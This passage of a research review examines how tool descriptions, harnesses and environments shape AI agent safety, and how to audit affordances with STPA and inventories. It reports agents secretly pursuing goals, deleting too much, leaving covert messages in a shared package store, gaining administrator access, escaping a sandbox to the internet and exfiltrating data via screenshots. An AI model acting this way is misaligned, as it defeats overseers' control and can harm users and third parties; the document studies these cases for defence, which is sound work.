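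The effect of human oversight can also depend on the model. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five models in 400 scenarios where an agent might secretly pursue a goal of its own. As in *Propensity Inference*, giving the agent an explicit goal had the largest effect. Telling the agent that people monitored its actions but not its reasoning increased this secret behaviour in several of the commercial models. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved, so the results do not show how common such behaviour is.

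### Changing only a tool's description

Editing a tool's description without changing what the tool does directly tests a signifier. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two copies of the same tool. The copies took the same inputs and had nearly identical names, but the researchers had edited one copy's description. They ran each request with the tools in both orders, because models tend to choose whichever comes first. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the tool listed second in 13.6%.

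One edit added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, about 7.5 times as often. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was 7.8. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models.

Other edits affected the two models differently. The table shows how many times as often each model used the edited copy as the original.

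| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the tool is maintained | 4.80 | 1.04 |
| A statement that Google developed it | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| An example of how to use it | 1.13 | 1.60 |

The tools let the agent do exactly the same things, so the description must have caused the difference. The experiment isolates the cause better than the work by Pan and colleagues on the format of tool definitions, but it measures something less worrying, because choosing between identical tools harms nobody. If the tools had different permissions, the same preference could lead an agent to use the more dangerous one. A supplier could also deliberately write such a description to attract agents to its tool.

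Faghih and colleagues used short, one-step tasks, so they could not test whether the preference weakens during a longer task. It may weaken, because an agent can learn from a tool's results that the tool's description was exaggerated.

### OpenAI's production harness

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI mentions this result for both the ChatGPT and Codex harnesses in its technical report.

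The harness and the system prompt changed together, so the effect could have come from either or both. The Codex system prompt encourages the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. To separate the causes, OpenAI would also have to test the production prompt in the research harness and the research prompt in the production harness. If the prompt caused most of the effect, that effect might fade during a long run, as the effect of reminders about scope did in Anthropic's replays. A restriction enforced by the harness would not fade, though an agent might still find a way around it.

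OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate, and a reduction this large takes many runs to establish. If a model originally compromised infrastructure in half of its runs, a 100-fold reduction would leave a rate of 0.5%. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 runs with no compromises to rule out a higher rate. If the original rate was 10%, it would take about 3,000.

Li and colleagues provide further evidence that the harness matters. With the same skills and no general prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 18% of runs in OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. Its success on ordinary tasks was similar (22% and 26%), so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers read both harnesses' source code and attributed the difference to their defaults. OpenClaw permits only a short list of commands, while the safety check in Gemini CLI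 allows a command when the check itself fails. This explanation is plausible, but the two harnesses differ in many other ways, including their built-in prompts. An experiment that changed only the default would test it directly.

### Searching for ordinary requests that lead to harm

All these experiments vary features that somebody had already thought of. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used language models to search for requests that lead agents to cause harm. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They looked for unsafe actions that went against the user's intentions even though the request was harmless and nobody was attacking the agent. They excluded simple slips, such as clicking "delete" instead of "save".

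In one example, a user wanted a new account with limited access. The agent changed a login setting for the whole machine, which made every account less secure. The user had not asked for this and would probably not have noticed.

The search begins with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark for computer-use agents. A language model looks at a task and its starting screen, suggests a plausible harm, and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. Other models reject rewordings that sound unrealistic or ask for the harm directly. This produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. The agent then carries out the request. If it does no harm, a model studies the record of the run and rewords the request again, up to ten times. The table shows how many starting points eventually led to harm when GPT-5 did the rewording.

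| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

For Haiku, the automatic judge rated the harm as high or critical in about one in ten starting points. Often, a vague request to clean something up led the agent to delete too much.

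These figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because a starting point counts as a success if any one of up to ten attempts causes harm, and the search chooses each new wording because it seems more likely to cause harm. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms flagged by the automatic judge and confirmed 79.5%. For the 30 operating-system starting points that had produced the most severe harms in Haiku, the judge flagged harm by Opus 4.5 in 93.3%, and the researchers confirmed it in 56.7%.

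Chance may account for some of the remaining harms that appeared after rewording. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks in which the original request had caused no harm in five runs. Five clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. If the original wording of a task caused harm 10% of the time, ten reworded attempts would produce at least one harm 65% of the time, even if rewording had no effect. Two methods adapted from earlier work found far fewer harms, so the rewording probably matters. Running the original request as many times as the reworded ones would show how much difference the rewording makes.

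The researchers then took 117 rewordings that people had confirmed as harmful with Haiku or Opus and tried each one three times on each of seven other agents. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the rewordings caused harm at least once, depending on the agent, and the share was below half for six of the seven. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 41.0%, so between 14% and 41% of its individual runs were harmful. Rewordings found with Opus caused harm with the other agents more often than those found with Haiku.

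A search like this can find a dangerous request that no researcher would have thought to include. Researchers can then measure the effect of the change with a controlled experiment, running the old and new wordings equally often on several models.

### Models that recognise a test

A feature's effect in an experiment may not match its effect in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues searched a sample of transcripts for signs of this suspicion. In 30% of the transcripts they checked, Claude Opus 4.5 said or considered that it might be in a test. The figure was 69% in one email scenario and 6% in the scenario about buying chips.

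The factors affected how often the Claude 4.5 models suspected they were being tested. For example, a threat of replacement might make a model more willing to misbehave, but also more suspicious and therefore more careful. The experiment would then measure only the combined effect, which could be close to zero. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affected behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

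Making a scenario more realistic may make models less suspicious, but it is hard to create a conflict of goals or a threat that does not look staged. The amount of irrelevant material in a scenario, which might be expected to make it more convincing, had only a modest effect on suspicion in two of the three Claude 4.5 models.

### Environments that nobody tested

A model's behaviour in some environments may not predict its behaviour in another. In *Propensity Inference*, GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 5,309 runs across ten environments. Applying the rule of three to those runs gives an upper limit of about 0.06% on the rate of such behaviour. But in an eleventh environment, where GPT-5 had to flag an incorrect automated decision while compiling a review, it did not do so in 678 of 2,248 runs (30%). Some models may have misunderstood this task, so the failures need not reflect bad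 intentions.

The rule was correct, but it applies only to new runs drawn from the same mixture of environments, and the eleventh environment was not in that mixture. More runs in familiar environments make the estimate for those environments more precise but no more relevant to a new one. Mythos 5.1's results also differed sharply between Anthropic's simulated scenarios.

The formulas above also assume that runs are independent, but the runs in which agents left messages for one another in OpenAI's package store were not. If researchers had given every agent its own copy of the store, they could have repeated the test thousands of times without seeing a message board. To study that behaviour, they would have to count each group of agents as one run and compare groups that share a store with groups that do not.

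## Examining an environment before an agent is put in it

Controlled experiments require running the agent, and they test the features of an environment that researchers have chosen to vary. Developers can also examine an environment beforehand to see what it would let an agent do. AI auditors and safety engineers have proposed ways to do this. None of these methods can list everything an environment lets an agent do, but a few simple questions would have revealed the message channel in OpenAI's package store before any agent used it.

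### Affordances as something to audit

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, argue that auditors should assess the affordances available to an AI system as well as the system itself. By affordances they mean the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment provides, such as internet access. They distinguish three kinds of capability:

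- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do if it had the right affordances. A model that knows how to browse the web keeps this capability when nobody has connected it to the internet.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its current affordances to obtain others.

For example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

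The difference between contextual and reachable capabilities comes from what Gaver called sequential affordances. Let *A*₀ be the affordances an agent starts with. Using them may give it a larger set, *A*₁, which may lead to *A*₂, and so on. Contextual capabilities depend only on *A*₀, while reachable capabilities depend on the whole sequence. OpenAI's agents could install packages from the start, and they could reach the internet through the package store.

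Gibson's affordances depend on the actor, so they are closer to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. In their framework, internet access is the same affordance whichever model has it, so a list of resources stays the same when a developer installs a more capable model. They allow for this by recommending more auditing when either affordances or absolute capabilities increase.

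They also recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, whether by adding a tool, releasing the system to more people or removing a safeguard. This applies during training too, because a system in training may already have dangerous access. The package store supports this, since the first notes there came from agents in training.

Their division of labour is less convincing. Deployment audits would cover excessive access that developers grant intentionally, and security audits would cover access they grant by accident. OpenAI intentionally gave its agents access to the store but did not intend them to reach one another through it, so each team of auditors could easily have left that problem to the other.

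### What safety tests let agents do

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026. In 26 of them, the agent had only a fixed, limited set of tools. Another 13 gave it broader tools, such as a shell, or let it plan over many steps with lasting memory. Only five ran real tools in containers, which are isolated software environments, or used live systems.

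An agent that does no harm with a few narrow tools may lack the means to cause any. Li and colleagues cite a study of scheming, which is when an agent secretly pursues its own goals. In that study, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Also, 24 of the 40 benchmarks did not measure whether the agent could do legitimate work, so an agent that did nothing could get a perfect safety score.

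The researchers also compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table shows how often five of the models behaved unsafely.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
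| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The researchers used Kendall's *W* to measure how well the four rankings agreed. *W* is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. Their result was 0.10, and they concluded that the choice of benchmark can reverse which model is judged safer.

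This result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. The AgentDojo scores are also suspicious, because every injection there succeeded against three leading models, while none did in InjecAgent. The researchers calculated the AgentDojo rate as one minus a security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the rates are inverted, and the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench would change from −0.53 to +0.53. The researchers' observation that models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces doesn't rule this out, because an inverted score would produce the same pattern.

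The counts of tools and environments do not depend on these scores, and they support the recommendation that every benchmark report how much authority the agent had and how realistic its environment was. Without this information, a developer cannot tell whether a good result applies to an agent with shell access.

### Hazard analysis in engineering

Engineers in aviation, rail and other industries have long examined systems for hazards before using them. Many traditional methods look for parts that might fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) traces the method to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA suits AI agents because they can use a working tool in ways its designers did not intend. The package store, for example, was delivering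 packages correctly while agents used it to exchange messages.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of analysis. Analysts first list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They then restate each hazard as a constraint, so "the agent sends private data to outsiders" becomes "the agent must not send private data to outsiders".

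In the second stage, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands affect and what information comes back. The controller, which gives the commands, can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. In the third stage, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The table illustrates the four possibilities with invented examples about stopping an agent.

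| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent is attacking another company, and nobody stops it. |
| Giving it causes a hazard | Staff stop the agent halfway through moving a database, which leaves the records incomplete. |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff stop the agent after it has sent out the data. |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Staff pause the agent, but it resumes before they have revoked its credentials. |

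In the fourth stage, the analysts work out what could lead to each unsafe command. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did this for a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, based on what real companies have published. They suggest that staff might stop the agent too late because the approval procedure takes too long, or because the warning is delayed or lost before it reaches the person who can act. Something like the second problem happened at OpenAI, where news of the message board did not reach the leaders handling the July outage.

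### A calendar agent, step by step

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues, revealing the reason, even though all three tools have worked correctly and nobody has attacked the agent.

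The analysis starts with the people affected, who are the user and the others invited to the meeting. The user values privacy and the others value prompt notice, so possible losses include disclosing private information and sending an update late. The researchers then ask which actions could cause each loss and write a requirement for each one worth preventing. In this case, emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and everyone invited must hear about a change promptly.

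A model might interpret these requirements differently from one run to the next, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that separate software can check before each tool call. One rule treats an event's details, and any information derived from them, as private from anyone not invited. Another requires one email to each attendee after every change. The software can respond to a proposed action in four ways.

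| Type of rule | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Always block | Private details may not go into an email to someone not invited to the event. |
| Always require | Each attendee must receive an email after a change. |
| Allow without asking | The first such email to each attendee needs no approval. |
| Ask the user | The user decides whether to include private information. |

The rule about derived information shows how hard this is to get right. The agent chose the new time for Bob's meeting because of the private appointment, so under a strict reading it could not tell Bob the new time. Somebody has to declare that the time is safe to share. If the software asks about every such case, users may start approving requests without reading them.

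The researchers tested their design in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a stated requirement. Without the design's rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With them, it found none up to the length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The result applies only to the model, not to a working calendar, and it assumes that every piece of data carries a correct privacy label, which someone has to supply.

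### Questions for a shared package store

A simpler inventory can come before a full analysis. The table applies five questions to OpenAI's package store as it was before the July rebuild.

| Question | Answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read from it? | Agents in many separate sandboxes | One agent can see what another has left. |
| Who can write to it? | The same agents, using shared credentials | Any of them can leave something there. |
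| What persists between runs? | Files and cached packages | A message can outlast the agent that wrote it. |
| What can it contact? | Public package sites on the internet | It may offer a route out of the sandbox. |
| Whose credentials does it hold? | Its own administrator credentials, as well as the agents' shared ones | An agent that took over the store would gain powers it did not start with. |

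The first three answers together reveal the communication channel, and a reviewer would not have needed to predict what agents might write or why.

A sandbox with no direct internet connection can still have an indirect one. If a reviewer draws an arrow from each part of the system to everything it can cause to act, one arrow leads from the sandbox to the package store and another from the store to the internet. This does not prove that an agent can get out, since the store is supposed to fetch only packages, but it shows that the agent's isolation depends on the store handling every request correctly.

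According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access in June through a previously unknown flaw in the store's software, and in July they used another to reach the internet. An inventory could not have revealed these flaws, only how much damage such flaws might do. That potential damage is still a good reason to put fewer credentials and connections in one place.

The wording of the questions also matters. After the July rebuild, a reviewer who asked which agents could upload files might have decided the channel was closed, although agents could still write messages in directory names. It is safer to ask what one agent can change that another can detect.

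An inventory of the store alone would have missed a separate OpenAI service that gave some agents controlled access to the web. On 26 May, agents with this access found Hugging Face tokens that other people had exposed online, and one agent used a token to set up a small relay for web traffic. People also belong in the inventory. In the Atlas scenario, for example, an employee could post in a channel that was closed to the agent.

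These answers are easier to give in hindsight, and nobody has tested whether reviewers would have found the channel beforehand. Reviewers would also have found many other channels, because most shared services let several users read and write, and somebody would still have had to decide that this one mattered.

### Why no list can be complete

A reviewer cannot list every hidden affordance, and a more capable agent has more of them. In July, an OpenAI agent combined two public services, one for testing web requests and one for taking screenshots of web pages, and recovered data by reading it from a screenshot. Neither service was part of OpenAI's environment, and a less capable model might not have combined them.

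A highly capable system may be dangerous even with very few affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine one that can only talk to researchers through a terminal. It might persuade them to give it internet access. Its contextual capabilities (what it can do with its current affordances) would be small, but its reachable capabilities (what it could do after gaining more) could be dangerously large.

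Hazard analysis can still miss hazards. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they describe their results as exploratory. A long list of hazards that looks complete may also make a developer overconfident.

Given this objection, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an environment cannot conclude that it is safe. The objection is weaker against the inventory, which lists resources and connections rather than everything an agent might do with them. A reviewer cannot list every message that agents could leave in a package store, but can establish that the agents share the store. Developers have several partial remedies for the affordances that an inventory misses.

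### Allowing little by default

A developer can start by giving an agent no access, then add only what the task needs. For a package store, this could mean giving each agent a separate copy containing packages that staff have already approved. Separate copies would stop agents from passing messages through directory names, even if no one had foreseen that they could. OpenAI now limits its research systems to approved destinations and uses two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a flaw in one layer does not defeat the isolation.

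Separate copies need more storage and maintenance, and an approved list will sometimes lack a package that an agent needs. The agent may then look for a way around the restriction, as OpenAI's agents did when their tools were missing, so tight restrictions work best when the agent can also report that it is stuck. Tight restrictions can also make an agent useless. Doshi and colleagues mention a strict policy that would block all email after the calendar agent has read the list of events, but the agent usually has to read the list before it knows whom to email.

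### Using agents to search the environment

An agent can search the environment for routes that people have missed. This partly answers the objection, because a test agent as capable as the one that will do the work may find many of the same routes. OpenAI is developing continuous tests in which its own models try to break the security of its research systems.

The search has to be large if many agents will later use the environment. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a certain route. A test with 100 independent probing agents has less than a 10% chance of finding it, but at least one of 10,000 later agents almost certainly will. The testers would also have to give the probing agents shared storage to discover that agents could use it as a message board.

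Searching on this scale takes a lot of computing, and people have to check what the agents report. It is also risky, since a probing agent that finds a way out may use it. Sharkey and colleagues compare such tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give an organism new abilities to study them. They recommend a risk assessment beforehand and, for very capable systems, official certification of the people who run the tests.

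### Checking that the instructions are true

Before each run, a short program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address. If the connection succeeds and the agent has been told it has no internet access, the harness should not start the agent. This check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. The program could also call each tool once and try the command for giving up, which did not work in one of those tests.

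Somebody has to write and maintain a check for each statement, and some statements are hard to check. A program can test a network connection, but finding out whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one takes a search and some judgement. Calling a tool to check it may also have real effects, so a payment function needs a test account.

Accurate instructions can also alert agents to capabilities they might not have noticed. For example, telling them that the package store can reach the internet might encourage them to use that connection. A prompt that mentions the connection should also state what agents may use it for, since Claude Opus 4.7 did not stop even when it knew its target was real.

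### Reassessing after a change

An assessment applies to one model with one set of tools. Carlucci and colleagues use the term "model swap discontinuity" for what happens when a developer installs a new model but keeps the monitors and permissions set up for the old one.

Slower changes can be just as important. Staff may grant exceptions to a permission rule, switch off an alert that has never caught anything, and approve more of the agent's work without adding reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can weaken every safeguard. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a security gap.

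Full reassessment takes a lot of work. A company with five models and 40 environments has 200 combinations to assess, and a sixth model adds 40 more. For comparison, Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to apply STPA to the reliability of its services. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The analysis was worth the effort, but no company could repeat it for every new tool.

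Language models can do some of this analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest ways that commands could become unsafe, but caution that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools, on the grounds that an unreliable analysis is also a hazard.

A company could reduce the work by repeating the five inventory questions after every change and doing the full analysis only after larger ones, such as a new model, a new outside connection or new write access to something agents share. Between reviews, it could track the number and age of its permission exceptions and how long it takes to respond to alerts, as Carlucci and colleagues recommend. They would give the detailed figures only to a designated auditor, because a public list of exceptions would show attackers where to look.
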